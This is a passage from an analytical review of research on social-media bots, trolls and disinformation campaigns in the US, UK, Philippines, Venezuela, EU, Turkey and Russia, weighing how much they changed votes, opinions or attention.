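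Respondents who mostly followed politicians and commentators from their own party were the most likely to have had contact with the trolls, followed by those most interested in politics. Bail and colleagues concluded that the trolls may have failed to polarise Americans because they mostly reached people who were already polarised.

### What these studies could have missed

Both studies cover only Twitter. Facebook estimated that 126 million of its users could have seen Russian content over two years, and neither team could examine them. Eady and colleagues also knew only which posts had appeared in a person's feed, not which ones the person had read, so some people they counted as heavily exposed may have scrolled past nearly everything. This kind of error usually makes a real effect look smaller, because the "exposed" group includes people the campaign never reached.

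The timing of the Eady survey is another problem. According to the US Senate Intelligence Committee, the agency had been active on social media since 2013. Anyone its accounts had persuaded to support Trump by early 2016 would have entered the survey as a Trump supporter, so the survey would not have recorded the change.

The posts may also have influenced people who never used Twitter, for example through a newspaper that quoted a troll as an ordinary voter. This would have shifted both groups in a survey alike, so comparing them would show no difference. Neither team could examine such effects, and Bail and colleagues say they could not test influence on the media or on which issues people cared about.

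Neither team could assign exposure at random, but this doesn't necessarily mean they underestimated the effect. Many Republicans who doubted Trump in the spring probably came to support him by November without any Russian influence. Because Republicans also received the most Russian posts, this shift should have made the posts look more effective than they were. The researchers still found no link, which makes a large effect on votes less likely.

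### The estimate that bots moved the Brexit vote

A much larger figure comes from Gorodnichenko, Pham and Talavera (2021), in *Social media, sentiment and public opinions*. They analyzed millions of tweets about the 2016 Brexit referendum and US election, and did no interviews. They flagged an account on any day when it posted unusually often, posted at least five times between midnight and 6 a.m., or repeated the same text at least three times. They also flagged new accounts that posted heavily. They counted an account as a bot if they had flagged it on more than half of its days. Bots made up 0.24 percent of the accounts in the Brexit data and wrote 12.4 percent of the tweets.

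In the first of the calculation's three steps, the researchers estimated how many tweets by people followed each bot tweet, using ten-minute intervals. They assumed that within the same interval, people could react to bots but bots could not react to people. A new tweet from a pro-Leave bot was followed by about two tweets from pro-Leave people and almost none from pro-Remain people.

They then used these links to estimate how many tweets people would have written without bots. On the day before the referendum, 62.76 percent of the human tweets that took a side were pro-Leave. They estimate that the share would have been 60.69 percent without bots.

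Finally, they converted tweets into votes by comparing the regions of the United Kingdom. Where the pro-Leave share of tweets was 1 point higher, the Leave vote was on average 0.54 points higher. The effect of bots on the Leave vote is then

0.54 × (62.76 − 60.69) = 1.12 percentage points.

The same method gives 3.62 points for the American election. By this estimate the bots helped Clinton, not Trump as newspaper readers in 2016 might have expected. Trump's share of human tweets was 48.09 percent, and the researchers estimated that it would have been 54.13 percent without bots.

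The weakest step is converting tweets into votes. Regions with more Leave supporters produced more pro-Leave tweets and more Leave votes, so the 0.54 mostly reflects where Leave supporters lived. Gorodnichenko and colleagues agree that the regional relation isn't causal and present it as a basis for prediction. But they have to assume that extra tweets produce extra votes to estimate how the vote would have changed without bots.

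The estimated slope is also imprecise. The paper's plot of the 12 regions gives a slope of 0.51 instead of 0.54, with a standard error of 0.50. The true slope could easily be zero, and the range of plausible effects on the Leave vote runs from about −1 to +3 points. Even if the estimate of 1.12 points were exactly right, Leave would still have won without the effect, with about 50.8 percent instead of 51.9 percent.

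The link between bot tweets and human tweets is better evidence, though people and bots may both have been responding to the same event, such as a televised debate. The researchers accounted for the number of news stories published in each interval, and their results hardly changed. But nearly all the people who responded to a bot were already on its side, and their response faded within two to four hours. This suggests that bots prompted supporters to post more, which isn't evidence that they won votes.

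Gorodnichenko and colleagues also looked for people who changed sides, counting any account that posted for one campaign, reposted a bot from the other and then posted for the bot's side. About 10 percent of the most active human accounts in the Brexit data did this at least once, as did about 6 percent in the American data. Since the researchers inferred a tweet's side from its keywords and hashtags, they could have counted a person who used an opponent's slogan to mock it as having changed sides. They also did not report how many people changed sides without reposting a bot.

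The American estimate covers bots of every origin and on both sides, so it doesn't strictly contradict the result of Eady and colleagues. But their result deserves much more weight, because they observed how individuals voted, while the American estimate depends on treating tweets as a cause of votes.

### Duterte's supporters in 2016

Surveys in the Philippines can help show whether a candidate's active online following included real people, though they don't record what each voter saw online. During the 2016 presidential campaign, Rodrigo Duterte's official Facebook page had only 73 posts, against 509 for his rival Jejomar Binay and 244 for Grace Poe. On average, more than 400,000 people reacted to each of Duterte's posts, at least 100,000 more than for any other candidate. Either hired accounts or devoted fans could have produced this pattern.

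In August 2017, 15 months after the election, researchers surveyed 621 Filipino internet users. Duterte's supporters reported choosing their candidate earlier and attending more rallies than other voters. They were also more likely to have voted the same way as their families. Because fake accounts cannot attend rallies, the researchers concluded that at least part of the online enthusiasm was genuine. They did not rule out paid trolls, and Duterte's social media manager had acknowledged spending money on influencers.

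The evidence for real support is reasonable but not strong. The sample came from an online panel with a median age of 29, and it contained many more Duterte voters than the election result would predict. His approval was above 80 percent by the time of the survey, so some respondents may have remembered supporting him earlier and more firmly than they did. The researchers also identified his supporters by asking respondents whom they had promoted on Facebook, which selects the keenest ones.

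A voter who made up their mind six months before the election could still have been influenced online by a year of reading posts that favored their candidate. In the same survey, 70 percent of respondents agreed that information on Facebook had influenced their vote. That information includes news and friends' posts as well as trolls' posts, and people are often poor judges of what changed their minds.

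### Beliefs about the Marcos dictatorship

Ferdinand Marcos Jr., son of the dictator Filipinos drove from power in 1986, won the 2022 presidential election with 59 percent of the vote. UP Diliman's *Social media fueled widespread dissemination of disinformation narratives* (2024) summarises research by the political scientists Aries Arugay and Justin Baquisal, who used surveys from the four months before the election. Marcos voters relied more on social media for information than other voters and were slightly more active in promoting their candidate, online and offline. Arugay and Baquisal argue that disinformation about the dictatorship appealed to people largely because of attitudes and grievances they already had.

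We would expect this pattern if social media had won Marcos votes, but also if his supporters preferred social media to newspapers and television, which had often criticized his family. To account for his lead, online persuasion alone would have had to move about 15 of every 100 voters from Robredo to Marcos, and there are other explanations. *Beyond Nostalgia*, a working paper on the family's return, mentions patronage and his alliance with other political dynasties. *Coattailing for Regime Continuity* (Mendoza, Deinla and colleagues, 2025), which used a non-random survey of 1,500 Filipinos, links his victory to continued support for Duterte's policies.

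The Marcos family's attempt to improve the dictator's reputation is a better test of long-run influence because it has lasted decades. *Digital Autocratisation and Electoral Disinformation in the Philippines* (Arugay and Mendoza, 2024) describes its main claims: that the country enjoyed a golden age under Marcos Sr., that Filipinos were more disciplined then, and that every later president had failed them. Marcos Jr. began posting regularly on Facebook and YouTube after narrowly losing the 2016 vice-presidential election. Arugay and Mendoza call the effort successful, but they do not measure who saw the posts or whether anyone's beliefs changed.

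Opinion polls record large changes in belief. Social Weather Stations (SWS), a Philippine polling institute, first asked about Marcos Sr. in 1986, within months of his fall. Inquirer's *Glad to be rid of Marcos* gives results from that poll, and Inquirer's *Writing on the wall barely noticed* adds the answers about brutality. *Survey*, by Viray (2016), reports a mobile phone poll from that year, and PhilSTAR Life reports the results for 2022.

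| Statement about Marcos Sr. or his rule | Year | Agree | Disagree | Neither | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| He was a thief of the nation's wealth | 1986 | 52% | 34% | 14% | Inquirer |
| He was a thief of the nation's wealth | 2022 | 19% | 47% | 34% | PhilSTAR Life |
| His rule was brutal and oppressive | 1986 | 44% | 44% | 12% | Inquirer |
| His regime did much oppression | 2016 | 44% | 30% | 26% | Viray |

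Agreement that he was a thief fell by 33 points. Disagreement rose by only 13 points and the share who took neither side rose by 20, so the country as a whole moved further towards uncertainty than towards the family's version of events. Newspapers report some of the 1986 results differently. For the related statement that he cared for friends who pocketed government funds, PhilSTAR Life gives 70 percent agreement and Inquirer gives 54 percent. Only 20 percent agreed in 2022, a large fall from either figure.

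Some of Marcos Sr.'s support is much older than social media. A few months after his rule ended, Filipinos were evenly divided about whether it had been brutal, and the Inquirer reports that SWS found similar results in 1995 and 1998. *They never left*, a 2024 article in the *Journal of Current Southeast Asian Affairs*, uses polls taken since 1986 to trace how Filipinos rated him as a former president. It finds that a generally positive view formed early on in nearly every group by age, sex, education, location and ethnicity. Many Filipinos also believed in 1986 that he had stolen public money, but people can think a president corrupt and still rate him well.

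This support was spread across age groups early on, which suggests that the online campaign found a receptive audience. If propaganda had created the support, we would expect it to be concentrated among young people, who have no memory of the dictatorship. The campaign may still have strengthened people's views or removed their doubts. The comparison by age is imperfect, because older Filipinos also use Facebook and pass on their opinions to their children.

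The polls can't show how much the campaign contributed to the later fall in agreement that Marcos Sr. was a thief. Anyone who was an adult in 1986 was at least 54 by 2022, so the polls were by then mostly surveying different people. The 2016 poll is weak evidence that beliefs about oppression had not yet softened when Marcos Jr. began posting regularly, but SWS used different wording and a different method. Duterte's presidency, with its praise of strong leaders, also covered almost the same years as the online campaign.

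A change like this would still be very hard to detect with Eady and colleagues' method. If agreement fell evenly from about half in 1998 to 19 percent in 2022, it fell by about 1.3 points a year, or less than 1 point in eight months. Even if the entire fall came after 2016, it would have been under 4 points in eight months. Their study of American attitudes could rule out only effects of about 8 points or more, so it can't exclude a campaign that works this slowly.

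## Natural experiments: what happened when bots were removed

In the American surveys, a campaign's influence was hard to separate from its choice of audience, because the people who received most of the Russian posts already leaned towards Trump. A sudden mass deletion of bots helps, because the people under study do not choose its timing. Researchers have studied three such deletions, in Venezuela, the European Union and the United States. The studies measured what people posted, which politicians lost followers and how often the news mentioned them, but none measured political opinion.

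### Venezuela, October 2013

On 31 October 2013 Twitter unexpectedly closed thousands of accounts that automatically retweeted President Nicolás Maduro. *Perceived Popularity and Online Political Dissent* (Morales, 2019) used the closure to study how a leader's apparent popularity affects what people are willing to post. It analysed more than 200,000 tweets from the six months around that day.

The number of tweets that mentioned President Maduro rose by an estimated 33 percent after the closure, and critical tweets rose more than others. For example, if 400 of 1,000 daily tweets about him had been critical before the closure and 600 of 1,330 were critical afterward, the critical share would have grown from 40 to 45 percent.

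Morales also estimated that likes for opposition leaders' tweets rose by 21 percent relative to likes for government leaders' tweets. If both sides had averaged 100 likes per tweet before, the new averages could be 121 for the opposition and 100 for the government, or 109 and 90.

He interprets these results as a spiral of silence in reverse. The bots had added many retweets to Maduro's tweets, and a critic who saw the totals might have concluded that most people online supported him and kept quiet. After the closure the totals fell, critics felt less outnumbered, and some began to post or to like the opposition's tweets. The change in how critics felt is an inference, because the tweets don't show how popular users thought Maduro was.

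The closure was itself news, so part of the rise in critical tweets could have come from people joking about the president's vanishing fans rather than from people feeling braver. The opposition's relative rise in likes could also be partly mechanical. If the closed accounts had liked government tweets as well as retweeting Maduro, and had supplied about 17 of every 100 likes on those tweets, their disappearance alone would have produced a relative rise of about 21 percent for the opposition. The rise in mentions is harder to explain this way, because closing accounts that repeat the president's messages should, if anything, reduce the number of tweets with his name in them.

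Other events are a bigger concern. On 8 November, eight days after the closure, the government forced electronics shops, notably the Daka chain, to cut their prices sharply, and some looting followed. Municipal elections followed on 8 December. Both events would have led people to tweet about Maduro, including many who were angry with him. Comparing the last days of October with the first week of November would avoid this problem, but averaging over the following three months would not. Morales's summary gives a single figure for the rise, 33 percent, and mentions neither event, so the figure may include some of their effect. The mass protests covered in *Elites Tweet to Get Feet Off the Streets* began on 12 February 2014, probably too late to matter.

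The Daka affair is less likely to have distorted the figure for likes, since cheap televisions should have helped the government's leaders more than the opposition's. The election is more likely to have distorted it, because opposition leaders were campaigning and their supporters had more reason to follow them.

Experiments without bots support parts of Morales's explanation. *Conformity and Silence* (Morales and Samahita, 2025) reports experiments from 2021 and 2023 in which a total of 3,152 Americans gave their views on trans women in women's sports and on whether people are too sensitive about race. They were then asked for permission to post each answer on Twitter under their name. Before deciding, some respondents read that a high percentage of earlier participants had agreed, and others read that a low percentage had. People who saw the high figure were more willing to have their answers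 posted, although it contained no information about which views the earlier participants held.

This effect appeared only among respondents who had not first read about people losing their jobs over their posts. Reading about the job losses by itself reduced willingness to speak only slightly, and the reduction was often not statistically significant. Venezuelan critics may have feared their government more than these Americans feared their employers, so evidence that others were speaking up might have encouraged them less. The experiment also differs from the Venezuelan case, where bots retweeting the president suggested that one particular side was popular.

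*10,000 Social Media Users Can(not) Be Wrong* (van Dalen, 2023) reports an experiment in which 1,225 Danish Facebook users saw a news post on a controversial topic. Users who saw comments from people who agreed with them were more likely to share a post they liked and to comment themselves. Fake commenters could presumably encourage a campaign's supporters in the same way. This fits the earlier finding that bots in the Brexit debate mostly prompted tweets from people already on the bots' side.

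The closure in Venezuela probably made critics more vocal. The timing fits, mentions rose even though removing bots would by itself have reduced them, and the American experiment shows that information about other people's behaviour can change who speaks. But 33 percent is an uncertain estimate from a single event in a turbulent autumn. It also counts tweets, so a few existing critics posting much more often could have produced most of the increase.

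### The European Union, July 2018

Twitter carried out a much larger deletion in July 2018, removing millions of accounts it had classed as malicious bots. Castanho Silva and Proksch (2020), in *Fake It 'Til You Make It*, used this deletion to identify which politicians in the European Union had the most fake followers. They had been collecting the tweets and follower counts of national members of parliament in all 28 member countries.

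According to Wells's summary of the study for the American Political Science Association, the researchers selected about 1,900 members who had tweeted both in the week before 9 July and in the week after 13 July. They compared each member's last follower count before the purge with the first one after it. The average fell from 35,022 to 34,604, a loss of 1.2 percent. They then grouped the members by type of party and by size of following. Radical-right politicians, especially those who strongly opposed the EU, accounted for most of the losses. Those with at least 50,000 followers lost an average of 5 percent.

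The timing makes this good evidence that the radical right had more fake followers. Its follower counts dropped sharply on 11 July, and politicians did not control when or how Twitter deleted accounts. If the lost followers were real people, there would have to be a reason they all abandoned one group of parties within the same few days.

Castanho Silva and Proksch (2022) originally described their statistical model as having "fixed effects" for party and country, but later corrected this to random effects. Fixed effects remove every stable difference between parties, including whether a party belongs to the radical right, so a model with a fixed effect for each party could not have estimated the effect of being on the radical right. Random effects allow that estimate but assume that the other differences between parties are unrelated to being on the radical right. The raw losses in followers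 do not depend on this assumption.

The purge shows which politicians had bot followers, but not what they gained from them or who arranged them. Anyone can make a bot follow a politician, and operators may have their bots follow famous accounts simply to make the bots look normal. Wells argues that fake followers attract real ones and that greater media attention can help radical-right candidates win votes. The comparison of follower counts tests neither claim. The purge would also be a poor starting point for a test, because few people would notice that an account had gone from 50,000 followers to 47,500.

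### The United States, from November 2022

Bots could help politicians get news coverage, since reporters may treat a politician's popularity on Twitter as a sign of importance. *Social media bots influence political news coverage* (Singh 2024, unpublished draft) examines what happened to members of Congress when technical changes at Twitter disrupted many bots.

Singh first estimated how much of each member's online support came from bots, using a sample of accounts that had liked or retweeted the member in the two weeks before and the two weeks after the midterm elections of 8 November 2022. Singh counted accounts as bots if they scored above 4 on Botometer, which by then gave scores up to 5. On average, bots made up 11 percent of the accounts for the 382 members with enough data.

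The disruption followed Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in October 2022. Many bots relied on the platform's API, which lets outside programs read and post tweets. The API failed repeatedly over the following months, and in February 2023 Twitter announced it would end free access. The draft dates the first outages to November in one passage and to December in another. Singh's main comparison treats the period after 30 November as the one without normal bot activity.

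Singh then compared politicians who had many bot followers with those who had few. Their follower counts had moved in parallel for the 11 months before the disruption. Afterwards the first group fell behind the second on Twitter, but not in Facebook likes or Instagram followers. This is reasonable evidence that something changed on Twitter itself, but the cause may not have been the bots, because some real users also left after Musk took over. Democrats had higher bot shares than Republicans, so liberal users leaving could have produced the same pattern. Singh replies that the two groups' follower counts were still moving together when Musk arrived, but the first outages came only a few weeks later.

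For news coverage, Singh searched for each member's name in GDELT, a project that collects online news from around the world. The average politician appeared in about five articles a day. Singh used a form of difference-in-differences in which every politician was affected to some degree, depending on their bot share. The estimated change in daily articles after November was

0.196 − 8.733 × (bot share).

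The estimated loss is 1.55 articles a day for a politician with a 20 percent bot share, or 682 over the 441 days that Singh counts, and about 0.32 a day for one with a 6 percent share. The constant, 0.196, applies to everyone, so only the difference between these two politicians, about 1.2 articles a day, is an estimate of the effect of bots.

That formula covers 533 politicians, including about 150 who hardly used Twitter and whose bot share Singh set to zero. When only the 382 politicians with a measured bot share are included, a politician with a 20 percent share again loses 1.55 articles a day, but one with a 6 percent share gains about 0.42. The gap between them widens to almost 2 articles a day.

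Singh had reliability ratings for the outlets that published about 31 percent of the articles. The fall associated with bots was nearly three times as large in lower-rated outlets as in higher-rated ones. Singh suggests that lower-rated outlets rely more on social media popularity when choosing stories. The lower-rated group included Yahoo, Breitbart and Fox News, and the higher-rated group included MSN, Politico and the *Washington Post*. Yahoo and MSN were the largest sources in their groups, and both republish other outlets' work, so the same story may be counted several times.

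Two details of the calculation make the estimate look less secure. In October 2022 the median politician appeared in only 1.2 articles a day, so most could not have lost 1.55. A small number of famous politicians, the most covered of whom appeared in 240 articles a day, probably account for much of the estimated loss. The margins of error also appear to treat each politician's coverage on each day as separate evidence, which gives more than 300,000 observations. But a politician in the news on Monday is often still there on Tuesday, and the draft measured only 382 politicians, so the margins are probably too narrow.

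The result also depends on the definition of a bot. When Singh counted every account scoring above 2.5 as a bot, a cut-off that other researchers have used, the effect disappeared. It grew steadily as the cut-off rose to 4.5. Singh argues that stricter cut-offs include fewer humans by mistake, which would make a real effect easier to see. But Singh was choosing among definitions that give very different answers, in a field that *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research* (2025) describes as plagued by biases and hyped results. The effect also grows partly because of arithmetic, since a stricter cut-off gives everyone a smaller bot share and each percentage point of bots then has to account for more of the lost coverage.

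The biggest problem with Singh's study is its timing. Its dividing line falls three weeks after the midterm elections, and bot shares were about 4.5 points higher in races decided by less than 10 points. Candidates in close races get unusual attention before the vote and lose it afterward, so their coverage would have fallen even if Twitter had never changed. The method removes changes that affected all politicians equally, but coverage of a candidate in a close race would drop more than coverage of a senator who was not on the ballot. Singh reports that coverage of the two groups was comparable before the disruption, which is some evidence against this explanation. A better test would leave out everyone who had just fought a close race, or look for the same fall after an earlier midterm election.

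The election also gave Republicans control of the House in January 2023, and the long fight over the new speaker put several of them in the news. Democrats, who had more bots, lost their committee chairs at the same time. Singh's data also include members who left Congress that month, such as Carolyn Bourdeaux and Mo Brooks, whose coverage would have dropped regardless of what happened on Twitter.

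In Singh's television data, politicians with more bots lost mentions on Fox News, MSNBC and CNN, as the theory predicts. But a gap also appeared on C-SPAN, which has little reason to follow Twitter trends because it mainly broadcasts congressional proceedings and political events in full. Singh estimates that C-SPAN mentions rose after November by about 0.07 a day for politicians with a 6 percent bot share, but by only about 0.02 for those with a 20 percent share. That gap was about 30 percent of the channel's average number of mentions, and the equivalent gap on Fox News was about 43 percent. Bots are an unlikely explanation for the C-SPAN gap, so much of the Fox News gap may also come from something else, such as the end of the campaign or the change of majority.

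Other research on the same elections suggests a smaller effect on journalists. *Social bots as agenda-builders*, a study of the Ohio campaign publicised in the University of Florida's *Social bots used in political campaigns can amplify messages and influence sentiment* (2026), found that bots mainly made campaign messaging more negative and had little measurable effect on the press. Bots may still win politicians some coverage, but Singh's estimate of 1.55 articles a day is too uncertain to show how much.

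### Private belief and longer periods

Even if Morales's estimate is exactly right, it measures what people said in public, which can change while private opinion stays the same. In the experiments by Morales and Samahita, respondents who knew that their answers might appear online gave more left-leaning answers on average than those who did not, and independent voters accounted for most of the difference. A rise in criticism of Maduro could similarly reflect opposition that already existed. The criticism might eventually also have persuaded undecided people who read it, but the data on tweets and likes cannot show whether it did.

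In the December 2013 elections, five weeks after losing its bots, the ruling coalition won about 49 percent of the vote to the main opposition's 39 percent. The price cuts at Daka helped it in some places, and nobody knows what the margin would have been with the bots still running.

Removals also tend not to last, which makes them a poor way to study effects over years. An Associated Press story carried by iNFOnews reports that, less than two years after the closure, Venezuela's ruling party was offering an app that automatically retweeted Maduro, and hundreds of accounts with typical bot behaviour were spreading government messages. Maduro had become the third most retweeted public figure in the world, after the Pope and the king of Saudi Arabia. Woolley (2015), in *Venezuela Ruling Party Leverages Twitter bots as Censorship Pushes Political Debate Online*, dates the story to August 2015,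 when Maduro's approval was below 30 percent. Armando.info's *The virtual troops of the Chavista revolution have their Matrix* reports that on another occasion Maduro complained that Twitter had closed thousands of his party's accounts "just for being Chavista". Venezuela therefore never had a long period without amplification that researchers could compare with the years before.

Opinion polls could in principle measure whether beliefs change after bots are removed, but they would have to be very large to detect a small shift. Suppose a platform deletes bots that were active in only one of two regions, and pollsters interview 1,000 people in each region before the deletion and another 1,000 in each afterwards. If opinion is evenly split, the difference-in-differences estimate (the change in the affected region minus the change in the other) would have a margin of error of about 6 points.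 An 80% chance of detecting a 1-point shift would require nearly 80,000 people in each of the four polls.

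## Studies of attention: trending lists and the news agenda

An opinion poll would miss a campaign that changed only what people talked about. To look for such changes, researchers have counted posts after a topic reached a trending list or after a group of news outlets covered it, and have tracked discussions that paid commentators joined. Some of the increases were large in percentage terms, but they faded within hours or days.

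### Fake trends in Turkey

Elmas, Overdorf and colleagues (2021), in *Ephemeral Astroturfing Attacks*, identified more than 19,000 fake trends on Turkish Twitter between June 2015 and September 2019, and more than 108,000 accounts that had helped to create them. The operators used a form of the hit-and-run method that Zhang and Ng describe. Hundreds of accounts each posted one tweet at about the same time, containing the keyword and random words from a Turkish dictionary, such as "to organize milk frost deposit panel". The operators deleted the tweets within minutes, but Twitter's trending list still counted them. In about 70 percent of cases the operators had deleted every tweet before the keyword reached the list, so a user who clicked on it saw no sign of them.

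This count is more reliable than most counts of bots. The researchers used an archive of 1 percent of all tweets, which recorded when each was deleted, and looked for bursts of nonsense tweets that disappeared together. Ordinary users hardly ever produce that pattern. In a test on trends the researchers had labelled by hand, the method raised no false alarms and missed about 1 percent of the fake trends. It would also miss any attack that left too few tweets in the archive, so the true total is probably higher.

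In the summer of 2019, fake trends made up an average of 47 percent of Turkey's top five trends each day. The share reached 68 percent four days before a rerun of the Istanbul mayoral election. The researchers estimated that about 95 percent of attacks put their keyword on the trending list. Prices started at 170 lira, or about $20. Nearly half of the accounts in a sample seemed to belong to real people. The researchers contacted 13 of these people, who either did not know that someone else was posting through their accounts or did not consider it a serious problem.

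Only 12 percent of 6,566 fake trend keywords from 2019 concerned political parties or candidates. About a third were advertisements, mainly for gambling sites, and another 19 percent were appeals to the government, for example to hire food engineers or pardon prisoners.

A place on the list did not guarantee attention. One fake trend advertised a café in the city of Samsun, and the archive contains no tweets about it except the operators' own. But #SuriyelilerDefolsun ("Syrians get out"), an anti-refugee trend that operators created on 3 September 2018, caused a national controversy. News outlets covered it extensively, academics wrote about it, and users of Ekşi Sözlük, a popular Turkish discussion site, added 265 entries. During the Istanbul campaign the following year, pro-government groups used the same method to promote the slogan "Because they stole", which accused the opposition of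 stealing votes. A pro-government news channel reported the trend as a wave of support on social media.

These cases are good evidence that newsrooms can mistake a purchased trend for public feeling, but weaker evidence that the trends redirected the public's attention. Many Turks already resented the refugees, and a genuine hashtag might have appeared that month anyway. Elmas and colleagues call the extent of the impact unclear because they could not see who had looked at a trend.

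### What a place on the trending list adds

Trending lists usually feature topics that people are already discussing, so it is hard to tell how much discussion the lists themselves add. People watching the Super Bowl, for example, tweet #SuperBowl whether or not it is trending. Fake trends are useful to researchers because they often aren't tied to an event that people would be discussing anyway. In *Effects of Algorithmic Trend Promotion*, Schlessinger, Garimella and colleagues (2023) used 418 of the Turkish fake trends from July 2019 and 75 hashtags from India's general election that year. The Indian hashtags came from volunteers for the ruling party, the BJP, who copied prepared tweets from shared documents and posted them at an agreed time. Of these hashtags, 62 trended nationally.

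The researchers removed the tweets that had created each trend and divided the remaining ones into two groups. If someone used a hashtag after an account they followed had used it, the researchers assumed they had found it through that account. They assumed that everyone else had found it on the trending list. They then looked for a jump at the moment the hashtag appeared on the list, using the model

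log E(*Y*) = *a* + *λD* + *τt* + *γ*(*D* × *t*) + *βN*.

Here *Y* is the number of tweets with the hashtag in a five-minute period, *a* is the hashtag's own baseline, and *t* is time. *D* is 1 if the hashtag is on the list and 0 otherwise, and *N* is the number of tweets from people who could have found the hashtag through an account they followed. The term *τt* allows for growth already under way, and *γ* measures how the effect of trending changes over time. The immediate increase is e^*λ* − 1, so a *λ* of 0.47 means 60 percent more tweets and 0.83 means about 130 percent more.

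Those two figures are the lowest and highest of the study's estimates. The increase amounts to only about one extra tweet a minute, because few people were using the hashtags beforehand, and it faded quickly. Elmas and colleagues found that a fake trend typically stayed on the list for 105 minutes, so even if the increase had not faded, the list would have added only about 100 tweets. The median Turkish hashtag in the study had 693 tweets. Reaching the top ten added about 4 percent more, which could be due to chance.

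Some of the assumptions probably make the effect look too small. Once a BJP account with millions of followers used a hashtag, the researchers assumed all those followers had found it there, even if they had actually seen it on the trending list. Only 2.5 percent of the Indian users counted as having found a hashtag through the list. In Turkey, another problem could make the effect look too large. The operators deleted their tweets partly so that curious users would see a client's own posts first. A client who knew when the hashtag would trend could post in those first minutes, and the study would count those tweets as an effect of the list. Neither problem seems likely to account for the difference between one tweet a minute and hundreds. But the study also counts only people who tweeted, and a hashtag could make many readers think about an issue without posting.

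The trending list reached people outside the campaign's usual circle, which matters for a party whose volunteers would otherwise tweet mostly to one another. Users who seemed to have found a hashtag on the list were less active and had fewer followers than the other users. In India, about 40 percent of their followers had not already seen the hashtag from someone they followed, compared with 20 percent of the other users' followers.

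Few of the people who joined in spread the campaign's own words. Schlessinger's thesis, *Quantifying Agenda Setting Effects on Twitter and Digital Media* (2021), found little evidence that the coordinated BJP tweets were popular. The most reposted tweets came from users outside the campaign and differed in content from the prepared ones. A campaign can apparently choose the subject of a conversation but have little control over what people say about it.

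### An experiment with news outlets

If reporters write about a trending topic, it can reach people who never look at the list. Singh's study of Congress left it unclear how often bots achieve this, but the effect of coverage itself is better documented. *How the news media activate public expression and influence national agendas* (King, Schneer and White, 2017) reports an experiment on that effect. The researchers recruited 48 mostly small American outlets, such as *The Progressive* and *High Country News*, and used 33 in the main experiment.

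For each trial, two to five outlets agreed to write about a subject within one of 11 policy areas, such as immigration or water. The researchers picked two consecutive weeks in which they expected little other news on the subject, tossed a coin to decide which week the articles would appear in, and used the other week as the comparison. They compared whole weeks because a national conversation can't be divided into people who have heard the news and people who haven't. They ran 35 trials between October 2014 and March 2016.

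The outlets published about three more articles on the policy area in the chosen week than in the comparison week. Twitter posts about the area rose by 19.4 percent on the first day, and the increase shrank to about zero by the sixth. Over the six days, the increase totaled 13,166 posts, which is 62.7 percent of one ordinary day's posts on the subject, or 10.4 percent of the posts over the whole period. The number of different people posting rose by 23.9 percent on the first day, so the increase did not come only from a few enthusiasts posting more.

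Random assignment makes this stronger evidence than anything on trending lists, but the size of the effect is uncertain. To save money, the researchers kept adding trials until the result became statistically significant, which tends to produce an overestimate. They give a rough margin of error from about zero to twice the estimate, or about 26,000 posts.

Another reason for caution is that only about 570 of the extra posts were on the articles' specific subjects. The other 96 percent were about the wider policy area. King and colleagues suggest that readers of an article about, for example, a protest over an immigration bill went on to post about immigration in general. This could be true, but it is a lot of posts for three articles in small magazines to cause, especially with only an estimated 26,720 extra page views. Counting only posts on the specific subject, each extra article produced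 about 190, not much more than the 100 or so tweets that a place on Turkey's trending list could have added.

Larger outlets may have larger effects. A *New York Times* story about fracking and drinking water, published when there was little other news on the subject, preceded a one-day rise of more than 300 percent in posts about water quality. The researchers picked this example after the fact, so it shows that such a rise is possible but not that it is typical.

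Coverage by some outlets can also influence other newsrooms. Schlessinger traced quotations between outlets and found that Russian state media had some success in influencing which topics and speakers other outlets covered, but little influence on the positions those outlets took. Most outlets, apart from news agencies, had limited influence outside their own countries.

### Whether opinions moved as well

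In the American experiment, the balance of opinion in posts moved by about 2.3 percentage points towards the view in the articles. This result was statistically significant only when the researchers combined data from five or six days. It doesn't show that anyone changed their mind, because the articles could have prompted more supporters than opponents to post.

Eight years later, Anand, King and two colleagues (2025) measured opinions directly in *Experimental Evidence on the (Limited) Influence of Reputable Media Outlets*, working with Focus Online, a large German news site. In four experiments with about 15,000 of its readers in total, they replaced the front page with a copy they controlled. In the experiment on crime, some readers saw a true story that crime had fallen for the fifth year in a row, and others saw a false one that it had risen. As soon as a reader clicked or scrolled,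 the page closed and three questions appeared.

Among readers who saw the true story, 68.5 percent correctly answered that crime had fallen, compared with 35.2 percent of those who saw the false one, a difference of 33.3 points. When the same stories appeared as advertisements from an invented site named TruthExpress, the difference was still 23.7 points. But the stories had almost no effect on whether readers felt safe walking alone after dark or wanted facial recognition cameras in public places. Experiments on unemployment, renewable energy and the gender pay gap also found large effects on factual answers and almost none on opinions.

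The answers to factual questions partly measure short-term memory, because readers had seen the story moments before. The researchers corrected the false stories immediately afterwards, as ethics required, so they could not test whether the beliefs would have lasted. Readers saw only a single headline and a short summary, so the near-zero effects on opinion do not rule out an effect from years of such headlines.

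The German experiments also did not test agenda-setting, the idea that news changes which issues people care about. Everyone in the crime experiment saw a story about crime, true or false. If the story made readers more worried about crime as a national issue, it could have done so equally in both groups, and the comparison would show no difference. The experiments' support for the minimal effects view is therefore limited to persuasion.

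### Trolls who changed the subject

Campaigns can also try to draw attention away from a topic, as Venezuelan legislators may have done when they tweeted about other subjects during the 2014 protests. In *Dictators in the Spotlight*, Sobolev (2019) studied several hundred pro-government Russian trolls on the blogging site LiveJournal in 2014 and 2015. He identified them from a list of accounts published by investigative journalists and collected about 80,000 discussion threads in which they had commented.

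A program scored the mix of topics in each stretch of a conversation. Sobolev then estimated how the conversation would have developed without the troll and compared this with what happened after the troll joined in. Trolls moved conversations away from politically charged topics, but they failed to promote pro-government topics and had no apparent effect when people were discussing poor growth, unemployment or rising prices. One plausible reason is that people are harder to distract from things they experience themselves, such as higher prices when they shop.

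The comparison assumes that when a troll joined was unrelated to where the conversation was already heading. This is questionable, because trolls may have joined when an argument was at its most political, and such arguments often cool down by themselves. Sobolev found different results for political and economic topics, which makes this less of a worry, since arguments about prices cool down too. The study also doesn't follow people after they left a thread, so it would miss any discussions that trolls ruined but people continued elsewhere.

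In Sobolev's study, about 38 percent of the trolls' own posts concerned political issues, compared with 36 percent for a random sample of users. More than half of the trolls' posts were about subjects such as films, travel and history. The trolls posted far more about politics at first and became more like ordinary users over about six months, probably to avoid looking like trolls.

### Why attention matters without persuasion

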